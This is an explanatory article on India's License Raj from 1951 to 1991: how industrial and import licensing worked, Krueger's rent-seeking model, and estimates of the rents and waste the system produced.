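# India's License Raj: Industrial and Import Licensing, 1951–1991, and the Rents It Created

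## How industrial and import licensing worked

The license raj was the system of industrial and import licenses, with related controls, that governed Indian industry from 1951 to 1991. In most branches of large-scale industry, a private firm needed an industrial license from the central government to open a factory, expand it substantially, move it or make a new product. A firm that wanted foreign machines or materials also needed an import license, which let it buy a stated quantity or value of foreign goods with foreign exchange, the foreign currency that the government rationed.

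Writers use the term "License Raj" loosely. Douglas Irwin's *Dismantling the License Raj* (2025) applies it to import controls, while Rashmi Venkatesan's *The Political Necessity of the Licence-Permit Raj* (The India Forum, 2023) applies it to industrial licensing. The two systems had separate laws and offices and, at first, different purposes, so this section describes each one before considering their combined effects.

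### Planning, scarcity and the crisis of 1956–57

After independence in 1947, India adopted a mixed economy under Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister until 1964, in which the state kept steel, coal and utilities largely for itself and private firms worked within five-year plans. Licensing tied the private firms to the plans. The government had announced an industrial policy in April 1948, and the licensing bill's statement of objects and reasons describes licensing all new undertakings as the way to develop industry "on sound and balanced lines".

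Ministers defended the bill on grounds of scarcity. According to Venkatesan, the commerce minister, Harekrushna Mahtab, argued in 1951 that a country so short of resources would lose badly if it met less urgent needs before more urgent ones. The colonial government had already accepted licensing for key industries in principle in 1945. Industrialists took part in drafting the bill and mostly agreed with the principle, though some thought the bill too broad. Venkatesan concludes that the state could use licensing for whatever it wanted to do, not just for socialist aims.

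In December 1966 the Bombay economist R. K. Hazari listed six aims of licensing that officials had given him, in *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy*, an interim report to the government's Planning Commission. Licensing was supposed to steer investment toward plan priorities and targets, prevent monopoly and the concentration of wealth, and protect small industries from undue competition by large ones. It was also supposed to encourage new entrepreneurs, spread industry more widely across the regions, and improve technology by securing plants of economic size. These aims can conflict. A large established company may well be the applicant best able to build an efficient plant, but licensing it would work against the aims of preventing concentration and encouraging new entrepreneurs. Hazari thought such conflict was inherent once key resources became acutely scarce.

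The *Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, 1951* came into force on 8 May 1952. It covered factories in the industries listed in its schedule that had at least fifty workers if they used power, or a hundred if they did not. Only the central government could establish a new undertaking in those industries without a license. A 1953 amendment extended the licensing requirement to any "new article", which included a product under a trade mark or patent that the factory had not been using. "Substantial expansion" also needed a license. The Act gave no figure for "substantial", but according to Hazari, officials took it to mean any addition of more than 10 percent to licensed capacity. If a firm disputed whether its expansion was substantial or its article new, the central government's decision was final.

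These requirements were not very restrictive at first. Venkatesan's India Forum essay reports that the government granted 1,142 of the 1,440 license applications made between 1951 and 1955, about four in five. In November 1956, a government speaker told Parliament that the provisions were "working very smoothly", with over 3,000 existing undertakings registered and about 1,450 licenses issued for new ones. Import controls, left over from the Second World War, were also loose in these years.

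The Second Five-Year Plan (1956–61) changed both industrial and import licensing. From then on, planners set detailed capacity and output targets for each industry (Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1975), in *An Overview*). They used licenses to bring private capacity up to the target and keep it from going higher. The plan also called for large-scale heavy industry, which needed foreign machinery.

India could not pay for its Second Five-Year Plan. According to Irwin, imports rose by 40 percent in rupee terms while exports stayed flat, and foreign exchange reserves fell from almost eighteen months' worth of imports in 1955–56 to three months' worth in 1958–59. In the plan's first nine months, India used more of its reserves than planners had expected to use in all five years.

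A government short of foreign money can try to earn more or spend less. Devaluation, a cut in the official price of the rupee, can help with both, because it makes Indian goods cheaper abroad and foreign goods more expensive at home. Nehru called the idea "fantastic nonsense". Most Indian economists also opposed it, because they thought foreigners would not buy much more Indian tea, jute or cotton at a lower price, and that India could not do without the fuel, food and machines it was importing. So the rupee stayed at its 1949 rate against the pound and the dollar while Indian prices rose. Foreign exchange became cheap at the official rate, and demand for it exceeded supply. Irwin tracks the gap using the black-market premium over the official rate, which rose from 5 percent in the early 1950s to 20 percent late in the decade and 50 percent in the early 1960s.

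That left rationing. In January 1957 the government cut the number of import licenses for more than 500 "less essential" items and abolished the foreign exchange allowance for travel abroad for pleasure or education. In July it let general permissions to import lapse, and in December it banned imports of many consumer goods. Irwin argues that the main purpose of the import controls was always to save foreign exchange, and that industrialization was secondary. Bhagwati and Srinivasan give industrial policy more weight, since the controls arrived together with the new industrial targets and automatically sheltered the industries that planners wanted. On Irwin's account, a different exchange rate would have removed most of the need for the controls.

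### One factory's approvals

A company in Madras that decided in 1965 to build an air compressor factory with 200 workers and equipment worth 6 million rupees (about $1.3 million at the official rate) would have needed an industrial license. New undertakings were exempt only if they fell below a limit of 2.5 million rupees.

The Government of India's *Registration and Licensing of Industrial Undertakings Rules, 1952* required the company to apply before it raised any capital from the public, began any construction or ordered any machine. The outcome depended first on which of three Ministry of Industry lists compressors were on. The ministry had kept these lists since 1962, Hazari explains, and could change them every six months. If the product was on the free list, the company got its license without a committee review. If it was on the rejection list, officials normally refused on the ground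 that the industry already had enough capacity. Only applications for products on the merit list went to the Licensing Committee, a body of officials from several ministries, which examined them case by case.

If compressors were on the merit list, the committee had to consider the government's approved plans for the industry under the 1952 rules. Where there were none, it had to consider the industry's existing capacity, supply and demand, and the availability of raw materials and machinery. It also had to report on the company's capital structure, the plant's proposed location and size, the railway capacity to serve it, the supply of skilled staff and any foreign partner. The ministry then had three months to tell the company it was approved, or to give it a hearing if officials were inclined to refuse or attach conditions. The three months ran from the application or from the company's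 last answer to a request for more information, whichever came later, so each new request could restart the period.

From 1964 the committee first issued a letter of intent, valid for a limited period, and the company received the license only after completing various preliminaries. The license made the company eligible for rationed materials and import licenses, on whatever preferential terms the government chose, but did not guarantee either. Hazari wrote that serious licensees found their licenses to be "no more than formal passports", to be shown at one office after another.

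The Directorate General of Technical Development, a body of technical officials within the Ministry of Industry, examined a company's project and its estimate of how much equipment had to be imported. Hazari had the impression that the same organization reviewed the same loosely prepared proposals at several successive stages. Licensing officials had issued letters of intent fairly freely because they expected closer scrutiny later.

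Applicants next needed the Capital Goods Committee's approval to import machinery. Those who applied in 1964–66 expected to import over 60 percent of their capital equipment by value, so for most of them this committee was as much an obstacle as the Licensing Committee. From 1957 officials tried to keep private investment within the available foreign exchange mainly through the Capital Goods Committee. By the 1960s almost no free exchange was available for machinery. Hazari found that officials issued capital goods licenses worth 3,960 million rupees over the Third Plan (1961–66), of which no more than 30 million, less than 1 percent, drew on the country's own uncommitted reserves.

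Nearly every applicant had to secure foreign credit, a foreign investor or something similar. A company might therefore look for a foreign partner, and the government also had to approve their agreement, including the royalties.

A company's supply of imported materials depended on a foreign exchange budget drawn up in Delhi. In *Import Control Policy*, Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1975) describe the procedure as of about 1965. Every six months, a branch of the Ministry of Finance estimated how much foreign exchange India would have. It subtracted debt repayments and embassy costs, and then normally spending on food, fertilizer, petroleum and defense. The rest went in blocks to the ministries in charge of public enterprises, to the Iron and Steel Controller, and to an adviser in the Ministry of Commerce who held the share for private industry. Lower officials divided the blocks among industries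 and then among firms.

A compressor maker got its steel allocation from the Iron and Steel Controller, its copper from another department, and its other inputs from the technical directorate's quota. The three offices did not routinely coordinate. For most goods, the company then took its papers to the Chief Controller of Imports and Exports, who issued the actual license.

### The two tests for an import

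At each of these stages an import had to pass two tests. A sponsoring agency had to certify that the company needed the item for production ("essentiality"), and a clearing agency had to be satisfied that no Indian producer made it ("indigenous non-availability"). Bhagwati and Srinivasan stress that the second test took no account of cost or quality. If an Indian firm made a similar bearing at three times the world price, the compressor maker had to buy it. The buyer also had to prove that it could not get the item in India.

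Import licenses included established-importer licenses for traders who resold foreign goods, actual-user licenses for producers importing their own materials and parts, and capital goods licenses for machinery. According to Bhagwati and Srinivasan, traders' share of licenses fell from over 61 percent in 1951–52 to less than 3 percent in 1970–71, as the government cut consumer goods imports and allocated the foreign exchange directly to factories.

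An actual user could not legally sell its license or the goods it imported under it. Officials reasoned that transfers between industries would upset the priorities by which they had allotted foreign exchange. They also banned transfers within an industry, though these would not have affected those priorities. Licenses often listed each permitted item and its value. A company with too much copper and too few bearings could not legally swap with a competitor that had the opposite problem, though some firms did so on the black market.

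A qualified actual user could in principle import anything on the Open General License list without a case-by-case review. The government could lengthen or shorten this list, so its length roughly indicates how tight the regime was at a given time. In the 1960s, Irwin notes, officials reset import policy every six months and published it in a volume known as the Red Book, which importers bought and studied for profitable openings.

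Once the compressor factory was running, the second test worked in its favor. The company only had to report its capacity and output to the technical directorate, and other Indian firms would find it hard to get a license to import a compressor. Any investor could foresee this protection before building a factory, whatever its costs would be.

### Rent, rent seeking and discretion

Economists call income above what is needed to induce someone to supply a good or service a rent, and the extra profit from a scarce permission is one example. Suppose the company imports a bearing for 100 rupees, including duty, when the same bearing would sell for 200 in the Bombay market. The extra 100 rupees goes to whoever holds the license, although the company's skill did not produce it and the foreign supplier did not need it as an inducement to sell. Bhagwati and Srinivasan estimated that import premiums,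 the gap between the Indian price and the landed cost, were often close to this example's 100 percent during most of the 1960s. A company that could not resell the bearing could still earn the rent by using it in a compressor and selling the compressor at the market price.

Rent seeking means spending resources to obtain a rent, legally or illegally, without adding to output. Paying a bribe is one form, and so is running a lawful office in Delhi whose staff follow applications from desk to desk. The economist Anne Krueger named the practice in a 1974 paper that used India as one of its cases.

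The third term, discretion, means an official's freedom to grant, refuse or delay a permission without following a fixed rule. Officials had little discretion over products on the free list, while the Licensing Committee had a great deal over products on the merit list. The Act did little to limit this discretion, and Hazari found that the Planning Commission had never given clear instructions on how to reconcile the conflicting aims for each industry or project.

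It is less clear how much discretion officials used in import licensing. Irwin writes that the system gave them a huge amount. Bhagwati and Srinivasan, who studied the allocations closely, found that when industries all claimed priority, officials mostly used "fair" shares, in proportion to installed capacity, employment or past imports, and departed from them only occasionally. Both accounts could be right if officials usually set the size of a firm's share by a rule of thumb but used their own judgment to decide which items the firm could buy and whether an Indian substitute existed. Those judgments could matter more than the size of the share to a factory waiting for one particular part.

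### Why two systems restricted more than one

If one of two Indian compressor makers had much lower costs, in an open market it would cut its price and take its rival's customers. Industrial licensing alone would limit this competition, because the better firm could not add much capacity, and newcomers could not enter, without permission. But the better firm could still buy more materials and run its existing machines for longer, and customers could import compressors if both Indian firms charged too much. Import licensing alone would keep out foreign compressors, but new Indian firms could still compete with the first two as far as Indian machines and materials allowed.

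With both systems in force, the import test kept out foreign compressors, while the industrial license kept out new Indian producers and held the better firm to its licensed size. That firm's fixed share of imported materials limited what it could make even with its existing machines, and the ban on transfers prevented it from buying its rival's share. Bhagwati and Srinivasan conclude that the two systems together virtually eliminated foreign and domestic competition, so a firm could be careless about costs and still survive.

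The argument that import controls could restrict investment on their own rests mainly on the logic of the rules, but modest reforms in the late 1960s partly tested it. During 1966 the government freed 40 industries from industrial licensing and, that October, raised the threshold for "substantial expansion" from 10 to 25 percent. Officials chose the industries largely because they needed little or no foreign exchange, and firms could use the new freedom to expand and diversify only if they spent no more of it. Bhagwati and Srinivasan judge that the regime remained about as restrictive as before because import licensing had not changed in substance. A firm that no longer needed an industrial licence was still not much freer to build if it could not get an import licence. However, two droughts and an industrial recession came in the same years, so import controls cannot fully explain the weak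 response to the reforms.

### The later layers

Other controls operated alongside the two licenses. The 1951 Act, as amended, let the government fix the price of any product of a scheduled industry, regulate its distribution by permit, and order a manufacturer to sell to named buyers, and no court could question such an order. The Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1947, replaced in 1973 by an act of the same name, required exporters to hand over their foreign earnings to the central bank at the official rate. Public agencies came to hold a monopoly on imports of bulk goods such as petroleum, fertilizer and steel.

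The government added other controls because licensing itself had disappointed. By the late 1960s it was clear that large business houses, groups of companies controlled by one family or set of partners, such as Tata or Birla, were succeeding under licensing at least as easily as they would have in a market. The government responded by confining the largest of them to a "core" of mostly heavy industries. The Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969 added a commission to monitor concentration. In Bhagwati and Srinivasan's judgment, these changes did not really succeed and contributed to weak industrial investment.

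Small-scale reservation allowed only firms below a size limit to make certain listed products. When the government gave licensed firms more freedom to diversify in October 1966, it barred them from 71 small-industry products. A 1984 amendment to the 1951 Act set out how officials were to decide which firms counted as small, using such measures as investment in plant and number of workers.

The import regime was probably tightest in the mid-1970s. Imports other than oil and cereals had fallen from 7 percent of GDP in 1957–58 to 3 percent by then, according to the encyclopedia article *Trade Liberalization Since 1991*.

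### Timeline to 1991

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1947 | Independence; the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act gives the government control of foreign money |
| April 1948 | The government announces its industrial policy |
| October 1951 | Parliament passes the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, in force from May 1952 |
| 1951–56 | First Plan; import controls are loose and reserves comfortable |
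| 1956–57 | Second Plan begins; reserves collapse and the government tightens import licensing throughout 1957 |
| 1960 and 1964 | The investment limit below which a new undertaking needs no license rises from 0.5 million rupees to 1 million, then 2.5 million |
| 1962 | The government begins subsidizing exports in earnest and sorts industries into free, merit and rejection lists |
| June 1966 | Devaluation, from 4.7 to 7.5 rupees per dollar, with some easing of import controls |
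| May and November 1966 | The government ends industrial licensing for 11 industries, then for another 29 |
| 1968–70 | Import controls tighten again; Bhagwati and Srinivasan put the average import premium at 30 to 50 percent |
| 1969 | Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act |
| 1973 | Second Foreign Exchange Regulation Act |
| 1980s | Partial reforms, which Irwin calls tentative and incomplete |
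| July–August 1991 | In a new payments crisis the government devalues the rupee and abolishes most import controls and most industrial licensing; the ban on importing consumer goods stays |

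## Why licenses were worth money, and estimates of how much

An import license was worth the rent that came with it, such as the 100 rupees on the compressor maker's bearing. Economists had always accepted that licensing used up some resources in paperwork and businessmen's time. Anne Krueger argued in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that the loss could be far larger, because firms would spend real resources competing for licenses, possibly until they had used up the whole gain.

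Krueger taught at the University of Minnesota. According to Conversable Economist's *A Conversation with Anne Krueger* (2024), she spent summers in the late 1960s and early 1970s in places like Turkey, South Korea and India, often on American aid projects, and talked to people who ran businesses. They kept one set of books for the government, another for the public and a third for running the firm, and she often asked to see the third, according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*. Her argument about import licenses resembled one that Gordon Tullock, another American economist, had made about tariffs, monopoly and theft in 1967. Tullock told his side of the history in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003).

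### Who gained from an import limit

Suppose Indian firms would buy 1,000 foreign bearings a year at 100 rupees each, but the government licenses only 600. The foreign supplier still charges 100 rupees, since India is too small a customer to move the world price. Indian buyers bid up the price until they want only 600. If that happens at 200 rupees, the licenses carry a rent of 100 rupees a bearing, or 60,000 rupees a year. A tariff of 100 rupees a bearing would also have cut imports to 600 and raised the price to 200, but the government would have collected the 60,000 rupees.

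A trader who resells the bearings at the market price clearly keeps the rent, but a manufacturer who uses them might not. A compressor maker that set its prices by adding a fixed markup to its costs would pass the benefit of cheap bearings on to its customers. Bhagwati and Srinivasan tested this possibility using the devaluation of June 1966, which raised the rupee cost of imports by more than half. Under markup pricing, the prices of finished goods should have gone up too. Instead, several import premiums fell sharply while final prices did not rise much, so the extra cost seems to have come out of the license holders' profits. Larger import allocations and then a recession soon made the comparison less reliable, but Bhagwati and Srinivasan thought the first three months were free of both.

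The government could have taken the rent by auctioning licenses, raising tariffs or importing the goods itself. It sometimes chose to import, moving trade in a few high-premium goods such as caustic soda to the state-owned State Trading Corporation. But the corporation often charged its customers less than the full premium, which passed rent on to them.

Some businesses wanted import licenses enough to commit fraud for them in the early 1960s. Under an export promotion scheme, the government rewarded exporters with import licenses, so exporters could claim more of them by overstating the value of their shipments. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (1970) recalled cases in which exporters had invoiced goods at around 149 times their assessed value. The committee had formed the impression that officials hardly checked for over-invoicing when issuing the licenses.

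### How applicants use up the rent

Suppose the government has 100 licenses, each worth 1,000 rupees, and draws the winners at random. Each applicant spends 200 rupees on travel, paperwork and staff time, whether or not it wins. If 200 firms apply, each has an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 500 rupees on average and costs only 200, so more firms apply. Firms stop entering when there are 500 applicants, because each then has a one-in-five chance, which is worth the 200 rupees it costs to apply.

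Together, the 500 applicants have spent 100,000 rupees, the entire value of the licenses. The 100 winners are each 800 rupees better off and the 400 losers are each 200 rupees worse off, so as a group they have gained nothing. The country has lost whatever the clerks, managers and train seats would otherwise have produced, and has no more bearings than before.

If officials charge each winner a bribe of 600 rupees, a license is worth only 400 rupees to its holder, and entry stops at 200 applicants, each with an even chance of winning. The applicants spend 40,000 rupees on applying, and the officials collect the other 60,000. Bribery appears to cut the waste by more than half, because a bribe moves money from one person to another and uses up very little in itself.

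Krueger replied that people also compete for the posts that collect the bribes. If a job in the licensing office brings in thousands of rupees on top of the salary, more people will stay in education to qualify for it, and some will stay unemployed while they try to get appointed. If they compete as freely as the firms do, they will spend up to 60,000 rupees trying to get the job, and the whole 100,000 is lost again. In a 2024 interview that Econlib quotes, she recalled learning in graduate school that corruption was simply a transfer. She thought that might be true of one or two isolated bribes, but not once everybody realizes there is money to be made and starts spending time and resources to get it.

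Her argument requires only that the chance of taking bribes leads more people to spend time and money trying to become officials. As she said, it does not require every official to take them. This step is still weaker than the one about license applicants, because people also want government jobs for the salary, security and standing, and a degree earned in the hope of a government post is useful in other work. A long queue for official jobs is therefore poor evidence of how much bribe income people were competing away.

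### Why rents could measure waste

Krueger's formal model applies this reasoning to a simple economy. People grow food, eat some of it and export the rest in exchange for consumer goods. Each worker farms, distributes imports or seeks licenses. Let *w* be the farm wage, *M* the quantity of imports and *p* the distributor's margin, which is the gap between an import's price abroad and at home. Let *D* be the number of workers needed to distribute the imports and *S* the number who seek licenses.

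Under free trade nobody seeks licenses, and distributors earn the same as farm workers because anyone who could earn more by switching would switch. An import limit upsets this balance. Scarcity raises *p*, and there is less distributing to do, so some distributors go back to farming and push the farm wage down. The remaining distributors now earn more than farm workers, and the excess is the rent. People leave the farms to seek licenses until

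*w* = *pM* / (*D* + *S*)

The right-hand side is the total margin on imports divided by the number of people who distribute them or are trying to. Once this average falls to the farm wage, nobody else gains by entering the trade.

The total rent, *R*, is the margin on imports minus what the distributors' labor would have earned on farms, or *pM* − *wD*. In equilibrium *pM* equals *w*(*D* + *S*), so

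*R* = *w*(*D* + *S*) − *wD* = *wS*

The rent therefore equals the farm wage times the number of rent seekers, which is roughly the value of the food they could have grown. Suppose the farm wage is 10 rupees, the margin is 30 rupees on each of 100 imports, and one worker can distribute one import. The total margin is 3,000 rupees, enough to pay 300 people 10 rupees each. Only 100 of them are needed to distribute the goods, so the other 200 seek licenses. The food those 200 could have grown is worth 2,000 rupees, which equals the rent of 20 rupees on each of 100 imports.

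This result is useful because rents are much easier to observe than waste. An economist can compare the price of a bearing in Bombay with its cost at the dock, but there is no national record of trips to Delhi to seek licenses. The waste is in addition to the ordinary economic loss from restricting imports, which a tariff would also have caused.

In Krueger's model, any amount of license seeking leaves the economy with the same imports and less food, however people compete. But the rents exactly equal the waste only if anyone can compete for licenses, applicants care only about their average return and not the risk of losing, and the farm wage stays the same as rent seekers return to farming. Krueger acknowledged that with limited land the wage would fall as they returned, so the rents would somewhat overstate the food the country could recover.

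The model also implies that giving one importer a permanent monopoly would generally raise national income, even though competition among importers normally helps the public, because nobody else would have any reason to spend money on getting a license. Krueger thought this left governments with a dilemma, since open competition for licenses looks fairer than openly favoring one group but wastes more resources.

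### How the allocation rule changed the waste

The form of the waste depends on how officials allocate the licenses. If they allocate them by installed capacity, firms have a reason to install more. Suppose two compressor makers with ten machines each receive licenses for 500 tons of copper apiece. One buys five more machines, and its share of the 1,000 tons rises to 600 while its rival's falls to 400. The investment may be very profitable for that firm, but India has no more copper and makes no more compressors. Krueger argued that a sensible owner might expand even with machines already idle, and that efficient firms would carry more idle capacity than inefficient ones because they earned more on each license. As national income grew and imports did not, the licenses would become more valuable, and firms would keep adding machines without increasing output.

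Indian officials relied heavily on rules of this kind. Bhagwati, Srinivasan and Panchamuki (1975), in *Static Allocational and Efficiency Impact on Growth*, found that idle capacity was worst in engineering and chemicals, which depended on imported materials. They used interviews, company reports and studies of single firms because they regarded the official capacity figures as almost meaningless. Firms exaggerated their capacity to get more licenses, while the technical directorate refused to recognize real additions because doing so would have increased the number of licenses it appeared to owe. The finding about idle capacity fits Krueger's account, although shortages of imported materials would have idled machines under any allocation rule, and strikes and power failures idled some too.

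These habits probably reduced the waste, since a false return costs much less than a machine and firms had less reason to buy machines that the directorate would ignore. Industrial licensing probably reduced it too, because firms needed permission for any substantial expansion. Firms that wanted more import licenses therefore had a reason to compete for industrial licenses first.

Under Krueger's second rule, which was common for consumer goods in developing countries, officials divided the permitted imports among merchants in proportion to what they applied for, and almost anyone could become a merchant. Suppose ten warehouses could handle the trade efficiently. If importing is profitable, more merchants open warehouses until perhaps thirty share the same goods, each a third full and earning only an ordinary profit. The twenty extra warehouses and their staff are wasted. This waste cannot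 have mattered much in India by the late 1960s, because the government had shifted nearly all import licenses from traders to factories.

When officials decide case by case, firms also spend money to improve their odds. Krueger's examples were trips to the capital, moving the firm there, bribes, and jobs for officials' relatives or for officials themselves after retirement. Bhagwati and Srinivasan pointed to the growth in Indian Airlines traffic into Delhi from Calcutta and Bombay, and thought it was probably a net cost of the controls. They could not estimate that cost, partly because they had no way to separate licensing staff from the rest of the bureaucracy. Firms' own accounts would not have helped much because, as Krueger noted, few firms specialize in rent seeking and most people who do it do not see it that way, so the spending is mixed in with ordinary business costs.

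Taking away officials' discretion would therefore not by itself have ended the waste. Under a strict formula based on capacity, firms have no reason to bribe officials except to get a favorable measurement, but they can still waste money on machines to qualify for more licenses. The waste arises because licenses are scarce and firms can do something to get more of them.

### Krueger's estimate for 1964

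Krueger estimated India's rents in 1964 at 14,645 million rupees, or 7.3 percent of a national income of 201 billion. For the details, she drew mainly on the Santhanam Committee, a government inquiry into corruption that reported in 1964, and John Monteiro's book *Corruption* (1966).

| Source of rent | Rs million | How Krueger estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 10,271 | 75 percent of the value of 1964 imports |
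| Controlled goods, such as steel, cement, coal and cars | 3,000 | Monteiro's lower bound |
| Railways | 602 | Commissions of 20 percent on purchases, plus small fees per wagon and per load |
| Bank credit | 407 | A bank rate of 6 percent against a market rate of at least 8 percent |
| Public investment | 365 | 5 percent of average yearly public investment |
| **Total** | **14,645** | |

The import row is an estimate of what the licenses were worth, while the railway and public investment rows are mostly estimates of money that people took illegally. This inconsistency has little effect on the total, because those two rows make up less than 7 percent of it.

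Krueger estimated that rents from import licenses alone came to about 5.1 percent of national income. Later papers sometimes mistakenly give this estimate as 7.3 percent.

The import figure depends almost entirely on the assumed premium of 75 percent. The Santhanam Committee had said that import licenses were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value, and Krueger chose a lower number to be conservative. Her figures imply total imports of about 13,700 million rupees, which can be multiplied by other premiums to get alternative estimates if the rest of the table stays the same.

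| Assumed premium on all imports | Import rents (Rs million) | Import rents as share of national income | All rents in the table as share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,424 | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 6,847 | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| 75% (Krueger) | 10,271 | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 13,695 | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| 500% | 68,473 | 34.1% | 36.2% |

The 500 percent premium at the top of the committee's range cannot have been the average, because licenses for imports worth 7 percent of national income would then have produced rents worth a third of it. If premiums that high existed, they must have applied to only a few very scarce goods.

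Price comparisons suggest that 75 percent was low for the goods that did earn a premium. Bhagwati and colleagues estimated that Indian prices in 69 sectors exceeded world prices by an average of 129 percent in 1963–65. Some of that gap was import duty, which went to the government. Bhagwati and Srinivasan's exchange rate figures imply that duties averaged about 30 percent of import value in 1964, which leaves a premium of roughly 100 percent for license holders. This matches their remark that premiums were often close to 100 percent in the 1960s. However, both calculations come from the same book, and Bhagwati and colleagues warned that market premiums could be very unreliable.

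The gap also varied enormously between goods. It was 609 percent for silk textiles and man-made fibers, 206 percent for iron and steel, and zero for food grains and fertilizer. The zeros matter because Krueger applied her premium to all imports, including food, fertilizer, petroleum and defense goods. These had priority for foreign exchange and probably produced little rent for private license holders.

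So Krueger probably used too low a premium, which lowered her estimate, and applied it to too many imports, which raised it. A premium of 100 percent on three-quarters of imports gives exactly her figure of 5.1 percent of national income. The same premium on half of imports gives 3.4 percent. A range of 3 to 7 percent seems reasonable for import rents in 1964, and her estimate is near the middle.

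Krueger had much better data for Turkey. She used the 1968 prices of a sample of goods that made up about 10 percent of Turkish imports. The goods were worth 547 million lira on arrival, cost 1,443 million after duties and charges, and sold for 3,568 million at wholesale. After allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup, she valued the licenses at 1,404 million lira, more than two and a half times the value of the goods on arrival. For Turkish imports as a whole, this implied rents of about 15 percent of national product. No comparable estimate was possible for India, where importers held huge numbers of licenses they could not legally sell.

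By the end of the period, some licenses had an open price. According to a court judgment published by Legitquest, a legal research site, a corporation advertised two transferable import licenses for sale in August 1990, and one firm offered a premium of 20 percent on their value. A single bid for one kind of license is weak evidence, but the low figure is consistent with India's high tariffs, which according to Irwin still averaged more than 100 percent when the 1991 reforms began. Import duty took part of the price gap that the license holder would otherwise have kept, so a license could be worth fairly little even when Indian prices were far above world prices.

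Krueger's largest omission was industrial licensing. She called it an important source of rents but excluded it because she had no valid basis for estimating its value. An import license covers a stated amount of a good, so its value can be estimated from the difference between the good's price at home and abroad. The value of an industrial license depends on what prices would have been if the firm had faced the competitors that licensing kept out. Firms also could not openly trade industrial licenses, so there was no market price to use.

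It would also be hard to add the two kinds of rent together without counting some profits twice. A compressor maker might earn high profits because it has scarce copper, because few other firms have permission to make compressors, or for both reasons. If the copper shortage is what limits its output, the premium on copper already accounts for much of the profit. The best-known estimate of the cost of the license raj therefore includes no figure for permission to build a factory.

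### Mohammad and Whalley's estimate for 1980–81

*Rent Seeking in India* (Sharif Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) put the cost of rent seeking at 30 to 45 percent of gross national product, much higher than Krueger's estimate ten years earlier. It used data for 1980–81 and, like Krueger's paper, assumed that the waste equaled the value of the rents.

Mohammad and Whalley's estimate is higher than Krueger's mainly because it covers controls on foreign trade, capital markets, goods markets and labor markets, whereas Krueger's table is mostly about imports. Imports other than oil and cereals had fallen to about 3 percent of GDP by the mid-1970s. Even if that share had doubled by 1980–81 and every such import carried a premium of 100 percent, the rents would have come to 6 percent of GDP. Most of the 30 to 45 percent must therefore come from controls inside India.

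Some of those controls have little to do with licensing. If the law or a union keeps wages in large factories above what workers earn elsewhere, the extra pay is also a rent, and workers may stay unemployed while they wait for such a job. Krueger mentioned minimum wages and interest rate ceilings as other causes of rent seeking, so it was reasonable to include such controls. But a figure that includes them is an estimate for the whole Indian system of economic controls and should not be quoted as the cost of the license raj.

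The assumption that all rents go to waste is also much harder to accept at this scale. It would mean that at least three in every ten rupees Indians earned went to people, buildings and machines that added nothing to output, even though most Indians still worked on the land in 1981. Indian controls may well have moved 30 percent of national product from some people to others, but it is much less likely that people used up resources worth that much trying to obtain it.

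### Whether people really competed the rents away

Krueger showed that competition could use up all of the rents, but she did not measure how much it actually used up, as the economist David Henderson notes in an encyclopedia entry on rent seeking. She argued that the rents were large and people had ways to compete for them, so it would be surprising if they did not. That is a good reason to expect some waste, but it does not establish whether the waste was 20 percent of the rents or 100 percent.

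Small changes to the lottery example make a large difference to how much applicants spend in total. Suppose 300 of the 500 applicants have offices in Delhi and spend only 100 rupees to apply, while the other 200 still spend 200 rupees. The last firm to enter still just breaks even, so the number of applicants does not change, but they now spend 70,000 rupees in total and the Delhi firms keep the remaining 30,000. If instead only 150 firms are eligible and each spends 200 rupees, they spend 30,000 rupees in total and keep 70,000. Total spending would also fall if applicants disliked risk, because fewer would enter.

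All three conditions plausibly held in India. Large, well-connected firms had an advantage in dealing with officials, and Bhagwati and Srinivasan found that sudden import cuts fell less heavily on them than on small firms. Only existing producers could claim an actual user's share of imports, and industrial licensing limited the number of producers. However, even a small group of eligible firms can waste a great deal if each spends more to get ahead of the others, and case-by-case decisions give them a reason to do so.

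Irwin counts license holders among the powerful interests behind the import controls, which suggests that they were keeping a good part of the rent. If competition for licenses had used up all of it, holders would have earned only ordinary profits and had little reason to care whether licensing survived. Their support is not proof, however, because a firm that had already bought extra machines to qualify for licenses would lose money from abolition even if those machines had never earned more than an ordinary return.

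Krueger considered the objection that many people find bribery distasteful and will not compete that way. She answered that competition requires only enough people who do not mind, and that in many countries it was impossible to enter most lines of business without some rent seeking. This seems right, but if honest firms stay out, the firms willing to pay bribes face less competition and keep more of the rent.

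Research on other cases also points to partial waste. Ignacio del Rosal's *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (2019) surveys attempts to measure the social cost of rent seeking and concludes that nobody should assume complete waste without further argument. The papers that test this assumption find that people use up far less than the full value of rents in seeking them. Direct evidence is scarce because data are lacking and people deny that any rent seeking took place, according to the abstract of *Rent Seeking* (2017), a working paper from the Munich research network CESifo.

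Tullock, who had the idea first, tentatively concluded in 1993 that spending on rent seeking in democracies was not very large. India was a democracy for nearly all of this period, but its licenses may have been an exception. Tullock's early work was about firms that seek tariffs. As Econlib explains, a tariff protects every producer in the industry, including those who did nothing to obtain it. Each firm would rather let the others pay for the lobbying, so they all spend less. An import license benefits only the firm that holds it, so firms have no reason to leave the effort to others, and Krueger's assumption is more reasonable for licenses than for tariffs.

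If competition used up half of the import rents in Krueger's table, the waste in 1964 was about 2.6 percent of national income. That share is only an illustration, but a loss of that size would have mattered to a government struggling to raise the national savings rate.

Even if only part of the rents was wasted, the total cost could have matched or exceeded them, because the controls did other damage. The economist Deepak Lal points out in the Cato Institute's *Post-Reform Rent-Seeking* that import quotas, industrial licenses and price controls also distorted what people bought and what firms produced, a loss that comes on top of any resources spent on rent seeking. Krueger's model includes a similar extra loss, equal to the cost of a tariff that would restrict imports by the same amount.

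Krueger's model values a rent seeker's time at the ordinary wage. A 1988 *Cato Journal* article, also called *Rent Seeking in India*, argued that where political opportunities pay better than economic ones, enterprising people will put their energy into politics and the bureaucracy. If the people who were best at getting licenses would also have been unusually good at building companies, their wages understate what India lost.

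## What the government's licensing files showed

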